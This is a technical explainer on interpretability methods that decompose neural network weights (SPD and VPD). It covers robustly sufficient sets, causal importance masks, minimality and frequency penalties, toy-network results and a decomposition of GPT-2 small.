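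The same requirement also rules out milder cases. Suppose a decomposition replaces a general mechanism $M$ with two copies of $M$, one for each of two kinds of input, and a remainder of $-M$. Each copy works with everything else removed, but keeping both copies and removing the remainder gives $2M$. Interpretability researchers use the term feature splitting for a method breaking something general into many specialised pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues expected the any-combination requirement to prevent this, and they report less of it in VPD than in the activation-based methods they compared it with. VPD differs from those methods in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requirement.

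### Combining explanations of different inputs

The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose $S_1$ is robustly sufficient on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ on $x_2$. Then

$$S_1\subseteq S_1\cup S_2\subseteq N ,$$

so the union is one of the sets $T$ that the any-combination test already covers for $x_1$. Keeping the union therefore preserves the output on $x_1$ to within $\varepsilon$. The same holds for $x_2$, since the union contains $S_2$ as well. Adding a third input, or a thousandth, doesn't make the errors accumulate. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start from explanations of single inputs, merge them into accounts of narrow tasks such as closing brackets, and eventually reach an account of the whole model.

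Joint removal doesn't give this guarantee, as the cancelling pair shows. Suppose A and B cancel on $x_1$, and only A contributes on $x_2$, where the output is 1. Under joint removal, the smallest explanation of $x_1$ is the empty set, and that of $x_2$ is {A}. Their union is {A}, which gives 1 on $x_1$ instead of 0. Under the any-combination test, the explanation of $x_1$ is {A, B}, so the union is also {A, B}, which gives the correct output on both inputs. This is the strongest argument for treating both parts of a cancelling pair as important.

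The union is guaranteed only to preserve the outputs, and it may be too large to explain much. If no two positions in a text shared any subcomponents, 49 positions at 205 each would use up all 9,972. A combined explanation stays short only if different inputs reuse the same parts. The guarantee also requires the sets to be robustly sufficient. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this, and complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because unused parts can together produce interference noise.

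### Sufficient, and as small as possible

A set can pass the any-combination test and still contain unnecessary parts. The set of all parts passes, since nothing is left to remove. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) makes a similar point about circuits, noting that the full model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does but is not minimal for many behaviours. The definition behind SPD and VPD therefore requires the set to be robustly sufficient and as small as possible. A part counts as necessary because it belongs to such a set.

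This is not quite the same as saying that the part "cannot be ablated", but there is a simple connection. If removing part $i$ alone changes the output, then $i$ belongs to every robustly sufficient set. The proof takes two lines:

- Suppose some robustly sufficient set $S$ does not contain $i$. Then $S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\subseteq N$.
- By the definition, keeping $N\setminus\{i\}$ preserves the output, which contradicts the assumption that removing $i$ alone changes it.

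When each part is either on or off, the reverse is also true. If removing $i$ alone changes nothing, then $N\setminus\{i\}$ is a robustly sufficient set that doesn't contain $i$. So removing parts one at a time identifies exactly the parts that belong to every robustly sufficient set.

Removing parts one at a time can miss parts that belong to a smallest robustly sufficient set. In the OR, {A} and {B} are both such sets, although removing either part alone changes nothing. "The necessary parts" of the OR could therefore mean the parts in every robustly sufficient set (none), the parts in one particular smallest set (either A or B), or the parts in at least one smallest set (both A and B). If importances can only be 0 or 1, a method that reports one smallest set must report either A or B, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

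Researchers often write as if this problem didn't arise. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour and notes that none of them states uniqueness as an assumption. In one of its examples, four of 56 candidate formulas mapped validly onto the same small network, which computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a related 2025 result in which the circuits found by one discovery method changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased. Several equally good sets could cause this instability, but so could noise in the discovery method.

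### The three tests compared

In the AND, the OR and the majority vote, putting a part back never lowers the output. If the output is 1 with only $S$ present, it stays 1 whichever other parts are put back, so joint removal and the any-combination test give the same result. The results can differ when some parts counteract others.

Cancellation is one such case. Another involves a disruptive part C and two parts, A1 and A2, each of which can block it. Let the output be

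$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a_1-a_2),$$

where each letter is 1 if the part is present and 0 if not. The intact network gives 1. Removing any one part still gives 1, and so does removing all three. But if the network keeps C and loses both blockers, the output falls to 0.

| Case | Parts whose removal alone changes the output | Smallest sets that pass joint removal | Smallest sets that pass the any-combination test |
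|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A and B | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| OR | none | {A} or {B} | {A} or {B} |
| Majority | none | any two of the three | any two of the three |
| Cancellation | A and B | the empty set | {A, B} |
| Blocked disruption | none | the empty set | {A1} or {A2} |

In the last row, no part appears to matter under either single removal or joint removal. The any-combination test requires one blocker, because C might be present. For that input alone, an explanation could leave out both C and the blocker. But if C is necessary on a second input, an explanation covering both inputs has to include C, and without a blocker it would give the wrong output on the first input.

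The result is still slightly odd, since a blocker is needed only because of C, yet C never appears in a smallest set. A reader who saw only the list of necessary parts would learn that A1 matters but not what it blocks.

### The same idea for input features

Researchers who work on formal explanation arrived at nearly the same definition by asking which features of an input determine a model's decision. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A robustly sufficient set applies the same idea to the parts of a network, where the parts in the set stay in the network and each of the others may be present or absent.

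In logic, a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped corresponds to a prime implicant, a combination of conditions that guarantees a result but would not if any condition were left out. For the OR, the prime implicants are "A is present" and "B is present". For the blocked disruption, the three prime implicants are "A1 is present", "A2 is present" and "C is absent". The third is false of the intact network, where C is present, so C never appears in a smallest set.

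Cancellation works the same way. The output is 0 if A and B are both present or both absent. In the intact network both are present, which gives the set {A, B}. Joint removal accepts the empty set because it tests the case where both are absent.

The comparison also shows how strict the test is. A sufficient reason must hold for every setting of the other features, including inputs that would never occur in practice. Likewise, a robustly sufficient set must work in every partly ablated network, although the model was not originally trained to work under any of these ablations.

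### How hard it is to find such sets

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how the difficulty of these searches grows with network size. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of successive layers of neurons, and treated each neuron as a part.

It is NP-complete to find a set of at most $u$ neurons that reproduces the network's output on one input when all the others are removed, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Requiring the set to work on all inputs puts the problem in a class that most computer scientists believe is harder still. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither do the kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

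They also define a necessary circuit as a set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. In the AND, either A or B alone qualifies, while in the OR only the pair does. Halpern's 2015 definition identifies these same sets as causes in the two examples. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe necessary circuits as the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share, but the OR has no such neurons. Finding a small necessary circuit is NP-hard.

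Their paper includes the on-or-off version of the any-combination test as a special case of circuit robustness. The circuit robustness problem is to decide whether the output stays the same whenever one removes up to $k$ neurons from a set $H$, and the test is the case $k=|H|$. They prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true.

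The special case is hard too. In a network whose first hidden neurons all output 1 and whose later layers evaluate a logical formula on those outputs, removing a neuron switches its variable from true to false. If the formula is false when all variables are true, the neurons are removable in any combination exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. So even checking a proposed set can be intractable, whereas checking whether its parts can all be removed together takes a single run. Testing every combination is feasible if $H$ is small, since 20 parts take about a million runs, but not for 9,767 parts.

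These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also identify an easier problem, finding a sufficient circuit and one neuron in it whose removal would make it insufficient. The rest of the circuit may be superfluous.

The any-combination test has one computational advantage. It is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a robustly sufficient set always gives another robustly sufficient set. Joint removal is not monotonic, since in the cancellation case the empty set passes and {A} fails. Hadad and colleagues prove that if a test is monotonic, a single pass of one-at-a-time removal ends with a set from which no part or group of parts can be removed without the test failing. That set may not be the smallest one that passes. If the output requires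 either A or both B and C, a search that tries removing A first ends with {B, C} rather than {A}.

To look for the smallest set of parts that passes the test, they use blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal makes the test fail. Every passing set must contain at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest that passes. On a small image classifier, they listed only the blocking sets of up to three neurons. This gave a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and in some runs the simple one-pass search had already found a circuit of that size.

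Their own tests vary activations rather than removing weights. They let the neurons outside a circuit take any activations they reach on a continuous range of inputs, and use verification software to prove that the output stays within a tolerance. This test is monotonic only if it allows activations from different inputs to be mixed. The two ReLU units in their cancelling pair always cancel when their activations come from the same input, so the third unit is enough. If the activations can come from different inputs, the pair no longer always cancels, and the circuit needs all three units. The monotonic version of their test therefore gives the same result as VPD on cancellation.

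To measure how much a single check can miss, they also searched for circuits on four vision tasks while fixing the removed parts at zero or at their average activations. Only 33% to 63% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole range of activations. The circuits found with the verified test were similar in size, and all of them stayed within the tolerance. But the largest network had only 72 parts to choose from, and finding each verified circuit in it took about 90 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search.

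## How causal importance is learned from random ablations

SPD assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ on each input, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the lowest mask value allowed for that subcomponent. If $g=0$, removing the subcomponent fully or partly should leave the output unchanged, and if $g=1$, the subcomponent must stay intact. Checking these importances properly would require the any-combination test, which takes far too many runs of the network. SPD instead samples one random combination of partial removals per input at each training step, and relies on tens of thousands of steps to cover enough combinations.

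### The training loop

Bushnaq and colleagues start from random subcomponents and repeat these steps:

1. Run the original network on a training input $x$. Record its output and the activations that enter each weight matrix.
2. Pass those activations to the causal importance function, an auxiliary network that predicts $g_c(x)$ for every subcomponent $c$.
3. For each subcomponent, draw a random number $r_c$ uniformly from 0 to 1 and compute the mask
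$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c .$$
4. Build the masked weights $W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top$ for every matrix and run the network with them.
5. Measure how far the new output is from the original one, add the penalties described below, and use the gradient of the total to adjust both the subcomponents and the importance function.

The formula in step 3 spreads the mask evenly between $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.2 gets a mask anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and one with an importance of 1 always gets a mask of 1. Because $r$ is drawn first, the mask is an ordinary function of $g$ with slope $1-r$, which gradient descent can use to adjust $g$. Drawing the mask directly from the range would give the same distribution of masks, but gradient descent would not have this slope to use.

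The error in step 5 is the stochastic reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\Big(f(x\mid W),\;f\big(x\mid W'(x,r^{(s)})\big)\Big),$$

where $S$ is the number of random draws per input and $D$ is the KL divergence for language models or the squared error for the toy networks. With unlimited draws and a loss of exactly zero, the importances would satisfy the any-combination test. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per input was enough for training.

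The minimality penalty pushes the importances down:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{min}}=\sum_{c}|g_c(x)|^p,\qquad p>0,$$

where the sum covers the subcomponents of all the matrices. A third term, the faithfulness loss, is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

Training needs both the reconstruction loss and the minimality penalty. Without the penalty, it can set every importance to 1, which makes every mask 1. The masked network is then the original network (provided the subcomponents add up to its weights), so the reconstruction is perfect, but every subcomponent counts as necessary. Training can instead set every importance to 0 if there is no reconstruction loss, and then no subcomponent counts as necessary. The coefficient on the penalty, $\beta$ here, controls the trade-off between reconstruction error and lower importances.

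Random masks can also detect the earlier cancelling pair, in which A adds 1 to the output and B subtracts 1. If both have an importance of 0, their masks are independent random numbers, and the pair contributes $m_A-m_B$ when it should contribute 0. The average squared error is 1/6, or about 0.167. Raising both importances to 1 eliminates this error and adds $2\beta$ to the loss, which is only 0.006 with $\beta=0.003$, the value Bushnaq and colleagues used for their smallest toy network. Training therefore keeps both importances close to 1, as the any-combination test requires.

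The exponent $p$ controls how large the penalty is for small importances. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty when $p=2$ but about 0.4 when $p=0.4$. Large values of $p$ make training easier, while small ones bring the penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance. The toy experiments used $p=1$ or $p=2$. In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues lowered $p$ steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training.

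In many activation-based methods, which penalise the size of activations, a value of $p$ above 1 would favour needless splitting. With $p=2$, splitting an activation of 1 into two halves lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5. In SPD, splitting a necessary subcomponent in two doubles the penalty, because both of the resulting subcomponents are necessary and each has an importance near 1.

SPD uses a second reconstruction loss that masks only one matrix at a time, because masking all of them at once gives a noisy training signal. This loss takes one extra run per matrix, which would be 24 runs for VPD's language model. VPD replaces both losses with one that masks a randomly chosen number of matrices in a single run.

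### One training step with three subcomponents

Suppose a network's output on some input is the sum of three contributions: 3 from subcomponent A, 1 from B and 0 from C. The importance function is partway through training and underestimates B. (These numbers are made up.)

| Subcomponent | Contribution | Importance $g$ | Random draw $r$ | Mask $m$ | Masked contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
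| A | 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 |

The masked output is 3.25 instead of 4, so the squared error is $0.75^2\approx0.56$. With $p=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the minimality penalty adds $0.1\times(0.9+0.2+0.1)=0.12$.

The slope of the squared error with respect to each importance is $2\,(3.25-4)$ times the contribution times $1-r$, which is −2.25 for A, −1.125 for B and 0 for C. The penalty adds 0.1 to each slope. If each training step subtracts 0.04 times its slope from each importance, A goes from 0.90 to 0.986, B from 0.20 to 0.241, and C from 0.10 to 0.096. Over many steps, A and B rise towards 1 and C falls to 0.

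This example simplifies the method in two ways. First, gradient descent adjusts the weights of the importance function, not the importances themselves, so correcting the prediction on one input also changes it on similar inputs. Second, training changes the subcomponents too. If B's contribution on this input moved into A, B could be removed and the penalty would fall. Training pushes the subcomponents toward rearrangements like this, as far as the rank-one form and the faithfulness loss allow, so the decomposition and the importances are learned at the same time.

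C's mask is 0.64 even though its importance is only 0.1. Unimportant subcomponents are usually still partly present, so the gradient still reaches them and training can raise an importance that has fallen too low.

### What the importance function can see

In SPD, each subcomponent has its own importance function, a tiny network with one hidden layer (16 neurons in most of the experiments). Its only input is the subcomponent's inner activation, the inner product of $V_c$ with the activations entering the matrix. A hard sigmoid then clips the network's output to between 0 and 1.

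A single number can be too little information to predict a subcomponent's importance. In the earlier 2×2 example, $V_2\cdot x$ equals 1 for both (1, 0) and (−1, −2). Removing subcomponent 2 changes the output on the first input but not on the second, where a later ReLU gives zeros either way. SPD's importance function receives the same number in both cases and has to predict the same importance, so at least one prediction is wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that telling whether a subcomponent matters may require information from later layers, and that without it, some subcomponents would be active when they need not be.

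In text, an importance function that looks at one position at a time may have to give two instances of a word the same importance, even when one matters more. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" probably matters more after "manager". They therefore put a small attention layer in front of the importance function, so that its prediction at one position can use information from others.

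VPD uses a single transformer to predict the importances of all the subcomponents together. At each position, the transformer receives the activations entering all 24 matrices, a total of 27,648 numbers. It is bidirectional, so its prediction at one position can draw on later text as well as earlier text. This makes sense because the language model may use a subcomponent at one word only to help it predict something several words later. The transformer is 2,048 dimensions wide, compared with 768 for the language model.

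Bushnaq and colleagues argued in the SPD paper that any method of predicting importances should work in theory. The importance function only chooses the range of ablations, and the masked weights still have to produce the output. This seems mostly right, but the choice of masks can carry information about the input, so such a powerful predictor might do some of the computation that the decomposition attributes to the model. For example, a predictor that recognised a particular sentence could keep a subcomponent that writes the right answer and mark almost everything else as unimportant, as in the lookup-table decomposition. Random masks and the faithfulness loss make this harder but don't rule it out.

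Whichever function one uses, SPD predicts a subcomponent's importance on a given input rather than measuring it by removing the subcomponent. The prediction can be too high or too low.

A subcomponent's learned causal importance can be too high when the function lacks the information needed to identify the subcomponent as removable, as with the ReLU. It can be too low when the subcomponent matters only under combinations of masks that random draws rarely produce, which is why VPD adds adversarial ablation. It can also be too low when ignoring the subcomponent increases the reconstruction error by less than it reduces the penalty, or when an input is unlike those the function was trained on.

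### SPD's toy experiments

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew, including those on which Braun and colleagues had tested APD.

| Toy network | Size | What SPD found | Result with APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 5 features in 2 dimensions, or 40 in 10 | one subcomponent per feature | pieces about 10% too small |
| Superposition with an added identity matrix | the same, with a 2×2 or 10×10 identity matrix in the middle | one subcomponent per feature, plus 2 or 10 for the identity matrix | failed |
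| Compressed computation | 100 functions, 50 neurons | 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, 50 in the output matrix | about 100 pieces in each matrix |
| Cross-layer representations | the same task with 50 neurons over two layers, or 102 functions with 51 neurons over three | the same pattern, spread over the layers | handled two layers, struggled with more |

In the superposition networks, where each feature was present with a probability of 5%, SPD found the right number of subcomponents without being given it. For the five-feature version, it started with 20 subcomponents, and 15 of them shrank to almost nothing. The other five pointed in the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000. The 40-feature version gave the same average similarity, and its subcomponents were on average 1.010 times as long as the true columns.

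The identity matrix tests whether a method breaks a general operation into many special cases. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) illustrates the problem using a network that stores the time of day as an angle. A rotation by 45° moves any time forward by three hours and can be built from just two rank-one matrices. A standard activation-based method would try to learn a separate feature for each time of day.

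The toy identity matrix likewise treats every feature the same way, returning it unchanged. In the small version, SPD used two subcomponents for this matrix instead of five. Many other pairs add up to the same matrix, so the particular pair matters little. But the network needs both subcomponents together on almost every input, so a researcher would group them into one component. The result supports the claim that SPD doesn't split features, at least for a matrix that does the same thing on every input.

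The compressed-computation network learned to compute $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs, which were each present with a probability of 1%. It used several neurons for each function. SPD found 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, one for each function, and each subcomponent connected its function to the neurons with almost the same weights as the original network.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each matrix exactly 100 subcomponents, so SPD couldn't have split the input matrix any further. They also said they were originally unsure what the output matrix's mechanisms were, so the rank-50 block doesn't show that SPD recovered a known answer. Bhagat and colleagues (2025) argued that the network is probably not computing in superposition, which makes it a poorer test case than intended.

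The cross-layer networks avoid the first of these problems. SPD had 400 subcomponents per matrix for the two-layer network and 500 for the three-layer one, and still found one mechanism per function. But the results depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the connections to the neurons were also slightly too strong, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't know why. They used the known answer to identify the groups of subcomponents that spanned several layers, so these experiments don't show that SPD could find the groups on its own.

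### Too much penalty, and masks below zero

Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the penalty coefficient on the compressed-computation network. They got the result in the table only at intermediate values. When the coefficient was too low, several subcomponents in the input matrix were important for the same feature. When it was too high, the output matrix split into about one subcomponent per feature, and importances that should have been 1 were far lower.

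The SPD paper attributes APD's split output matrix to a poor choice of $k$, but a poor choice of $\beta$ led SPD to much the same result. The argument for SPD is that setting $\beta$ too high also produces a large reconstruction error, which a researcher can notice without knowing the correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend checking that the error is no larger than interference between unused mechanisms could explain, and that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. They say $\beta$ can be set much less precisely than APD's $k$. With no training noise, perfect numerical precision and no interference, even a tiny positive $\beta$ should be enough.

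An implementation detail may have caused part of the splitting. A hard sigmoid is flat below 0, so a prediction that falls there receives no gradient and can get stuck. To prevent this, SPD computed its masks with a "lower-leaky" version with a slope of 0.01 below 0. A raw prediction of −20 allowed masks as low as −0.2. Bushnaq and colleagues considered this safe because it should usually be possible to scale an unimportant subcomponent below zero.

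A negative mask, however, goes beyond removing the subcomponent and adds a reversed copy of it. Suppose a subcomponent contributes $z=1$ and a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The output is 0 whether the subcomponent is present or absent, but a mask of −0.2 makes it 0.2.

The minimality penalty couldn't discourage negative values, because it used a different version of the sigmoid that output 0 in their place. The published plots didn't show negative values either, because they used the same version as the penalty, according to Goodfire's *SPD paper report*, which collects the training runs.

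When they announced VPD in 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that the lower-leaky sigmoid "appears to have been the problem" and that negative causal importances are a bad idea. They were probably referring to the splitting of the output matrix. If so, the splitting is evidence more about SPD's implementation than about the definition of causal importance.

### From toy networks to GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith first applied SPD to a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP layers. Its task was a simple form of induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. Each sequence of 64 tokens contained a special marker at a random position and again at the end, and the model had to predict the token that followed the first marker. This takes two steps. The first layer adds information to that token's position showing that the previous token was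 a marker. The second layer uses this information to attend from the final marker to that position and copy the token.

Each layer has a query matrix and a key matrix, which determine where attention goes, and a value matrix, which determines what information it carries. SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix. It used 11 in the second layer's value matrix, which has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, and one in each of the other five matrices. The subcomponents were active mainly at the positions that the two steps require.

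With every mask set exactly to its importance, the masked model reproduced the original output with an error of about 0.0001. This is weak evidence that the decomposition is faithful, because Christensen and Smith included a reconstruction loss with the same masking in training. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that almost perfect reconstruction under that masking is then trivial to achieve. The attention patterns matched well in the second layer, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but less well in the first, at 0.385. That mismatch may be harmless, because training used only the prediction at the final token, which most of the first layer's attention doesn't affect.

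Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, training can easily reach a false solution in which a few new subcomponents in the last layer produce the right word and most of the model's real mechanisms are marked unimportant. They report that they often saw signs of this, with one layer, usually the last, keeping more active subcomponents than it should, which allowed the others to have very few. To counter this, they masked random subsets of the layers and left the rest of the original model in place. A newly built mechanism then can't rely on the other layers being masked, and may clash with the original weights.

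The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents across the two sentences. In the first MLP layer, two were active only for the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only for "Woods". Christensen and Smith suppressed the corresponding directions in GPT-2's original weights. This sharply reduced the probability of the right sport for the targeted athlete and had little effect on the other sentence or on a set of 100 factual statements. For Bryant, the largest drop required suppressing the directions for both names. The edited model could still output "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

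Testing the edit on the original weights is a strength, because a mechanism that existed only in the masked model would probably have failed. The result shows that the directions matter for these two facts, but not that the first MLP layer stores the facts, as Christensen and Smith tentatively suggest. They cite earlier work which found that one can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. Their own experiment supports this. When they zeroed out the entire layer where editing worked best for the Bryant sentence, the model still recalled the fact. Two sentences are also too few to show much about what else these subcomponents do.

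The count of 96 also leaves out some of the computation. An attention layer with no active subcomponents in its query and key matrices still averages information evenly across positions, and the model may be using that average.

Bushnaq and colleagues noted in 2026 that nobody applying SPD had measured how well a decomposition holds up under adversarial ablation. When they trained with random ablations alone on larger models, including language models, they found several problems that hadn't appeared in the toy networks.

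## What a causal importance between 0 and 1 means

A subcomponent's causal importance is the lowest value its mask may take. Bushnaq and colleagues explain in the SPD paper that an importance of 0.95 means one can remove up to 5% of the subcomponent without significantly affecting the output. Causal importance therefore measures how far one can scale the subcomponent down. Whenever a network has more of something than it needs, this differs from how much the subcomponent contributes, though the two are easy to confuse.

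Suppose the later layers compute $2-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-s)$, which equals $s$ up to $s=2$ and stays at 2 for larger $s$. If a single part supplies $s=10$, the output stays at 2 as long as the part's mask is at least 0.2. If the part supplies only $s=2.5$, the mask has to be at least 0.8. The part therefore gets a quarter of the importance when it supplies four times as much, even though removing it takes the output from 2 to 0 in both cases.

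Christensen and Smith write that a causally important subcomponent "should have high impact on the output". Under the strict definition, high impact is neither necessary nor sufficient for high importance. The part that supplies 10 has a high impact but a low importance. A part that adds only 0.001 to an output with no threshold has an importance of 1, because turning it down at all changes the output.

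Language models probably have slack of this kind, because a softmax saturates. In the earlier example, one component gives the first of two options a 10-point lead in logits. Removing half of the component leaves a lead of 5, so the first option still has a probability of 0.993 and the KL divergence is about 0.006. Removing all of it raises the KL divergence to 0.69, so removing the first half accounts for less than 1% of the total.

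Bushnaq and colleagues use a separate number, the subcomponent activation $\lVert U_c\rVert\,(V_c\cdot x)$, for the strength of a subcomponent's response. In the 2×2 example, subcomponent 2 has an activation of about 1.41 on both (1, 0) and (−1, −2), but its importance is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, where the ReLU blocks its effect on the output. Neither number measures how much the output would change if the subcomponent were removed.

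### Two redundant parts, turned down together

Partial removal changes the OR from the earlier sections. Parts A and B each supply 1, and the output needs a total of at least 1. The masks can fall as low as $g_A$ and $g_B$ at the same time, so the any-combination test requires

$$g_A+g_B\ge 1 .$$

The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass, and so do (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7). All of them give a reconstruction error of exactly zero, so the minimality penalty $g_A^p+g_B^p$ decides between them:

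| Exponent $p$ | Penalty for (1, 0) | Penalty for (0.5, 0.5) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.52 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |

VPD lowers $p$ linearly from 2 to 0.4 over 400,000 training steps, so $p$ passes 1 at step 250,000. For the same network and input, the penalty favours giving both parts an importance of 0.5 before that step, and giving one part 1 and the other 0 after it.

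Below $p=1$, small differences between the importances grow. If the importances are 0.4 and 0.6, the slope of the penalty at $p=0.4$ is about 0.69 for the lower one and 0.54 for the higher one. Training therefore pushes the lower one down harder, and the reconstruction error then keeps the higher one from falling. Which part ends up "necessary" can depend on which had the slightly higher importance when $p$ fell below 1.

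Training can merge A and B instead of keeping one and dropping the other if they belong to the same matrix and have the same input direction, because their sum is then still a rank-one matrix. A merged subcomponent that supplies 2 needs an importance of only 0.5. At $p=0.4$ its penalty is 0.76, less than the penalty of 1 for keeping A and dropping B. Redundant parts in different layers can't be merged this way.

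The SPD paper (Bushnaq et al.) distinguishes causal importance from the dependence that philosophers such as Lewis had in mind. If a network compensates for the loss of a subcomponent, that subcomponent may be causally important for an output that doesn't depend on it. The OR example shows that the penalty can also determine the size of that importance.

### The price of a small error

The examples so far have required zero error. Training allows some error, because it minimises the sum of the reconstruction error and the penalty. In practice, "without changing the output" therefore means that the reconstruction error rises by less than the penalty falls.

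For a part that adds $z$ to an output with no threshold, one can work out the result exactly. If the mask is uniform between $g$ and 1, the average squared error is $z^2(1-g)^2/3$, so the best importance minimises

$$\frac{z^2(1-g)^2}{3}+\beta g^p .$$

With $\beta=0.003$, as in the cancelling-pair example, this gives:

| Contribution $z$ | Best importance, $p=2$ | Best importance, $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
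| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Under the strict definition, every entry would be 1. With $p=2$, any part that contributes at all gets some importance. With $p=0.4$, the best importance jumps directly from 0 to about 0.75 as $z$ passes a cut-off near 0.093. This fits what Bushnaq and colleagues report, that the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance starts high in training and falls steadily as $p$ decreases.

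A fractional importance therefore doesn't determine how much the output would change if the part were removed. A part that alone supplies 2.5 where 2 is needed gets about 0.8, and removing it destroys the output. A part that contributes only 0.10, all of it needed, also gets about 0.8, but removing it barely changes the output.

The same trade-off explains why importances in SPD's toy network fell far below 1 when the penalty coefficient was too high. It doesn't explain why the output matrix split in those runs. The splitting largely disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues stopped masks from going below zero.

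In VPD, the stochastic and adversarial reconstruction losses each have a coefficient of 0.5, and the minimality penalty has a coefficient of 0.0002. If ablating a subcomponent raises both reconstruction losses by the same amount, each one-unit decrease in the minimality penalty, before weighting, offsets a 0.0002 increase in KL divergence. A second penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, raises the increase in KL divergence that ablation can offset.

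### Why frequent use costs more

The second penalty exists because rank-one matrices are not always simple. For example, two unrelated circuits in the same matrix, A and B, can be used on different inputs but add up to a rank-one matrix, so one subcomponent can hold both. The minimality penalty doesn't favor separating them, because 100 uses of A and 100 uses of B add 200 to the penalty whether one subcomponent or two account for them.

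In some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed strongly along $V_c$ and the other when they pointed strongly against it. They also cite a theoretical construction in which 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers 21 neurons wide, in groups of eight that share neurons. If the minimality penalty were the only constraint, eight subcomponents that each contain eight circuits would satisfy it.

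Their remedy is the frequency penalty, which grows slightly faster than the number of uses. Let $s$ be a subcomponent's importances, each raised to the power $p$, added up over all the text positions in a training batch. With VPD's coefficients, the two penalties for that subcomponent are together proportional to

$$s+\tfrac12\,s\log_2(1+s).$$

In the example, the penalty is about 965 for one subcomponent with $s=200$ and 866 for two with $s=100$ each, so separating the circuits now lowers the penalty. If A and B were always used at the same positions, a single subcomponent would have $s=100$ and a penalty of 433, so keeping them together would be better.

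One justification for the logarithm is description length. Storing a subcomponent with finite precision introduces a rounding error, which does damage wherever the subcomponent is important. A subcomponent that is important more often therefore needs a smaller error. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent that is important four times as often needs one more bit of precision per number. This assumes the error does no harm where the importance is 0. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

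The penalty is meant to make the pieces simple, but it works by charging for importance, so it also affects which pieces count as necessary. A VPD batch has 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. From the formula, one can calculate what it costs to give a subcomponent an importance of 1 at one more position:

| Other positions where it has importance 1 | Added penalty, in units | Equivalent KL divergence |
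|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 0.0003 |
| 33 (0.1%) | 4.3 | 0.0009 |
| 328 (1%) | 5.9 | 0.0012 |
| all | 9.2 | 0.0018 |

Suppose that removing either of two subcomponents at a certain position would raise the KL divergence by 0.001. If the first is important nowhere else, keeping it gives a lower total loss than dropping it, but if the second is important at 1% of positions, dropping it gives the lower loss. The two matter equally to this prediction, but the frequency penalty makes the result depend on how often each is important in other texts. The penalty can also break the tie between A and B in the OR, in favour of the one the network uses less often elsewhere.

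The penalty depends on the batch size too. Doubling the batch doubles $s$ for a regularly used subcomponent and adds half a unit to the penalty for each use. Changing the batch size without adjusting the minimality coefficient to compensate would therefore change the importances slightly.

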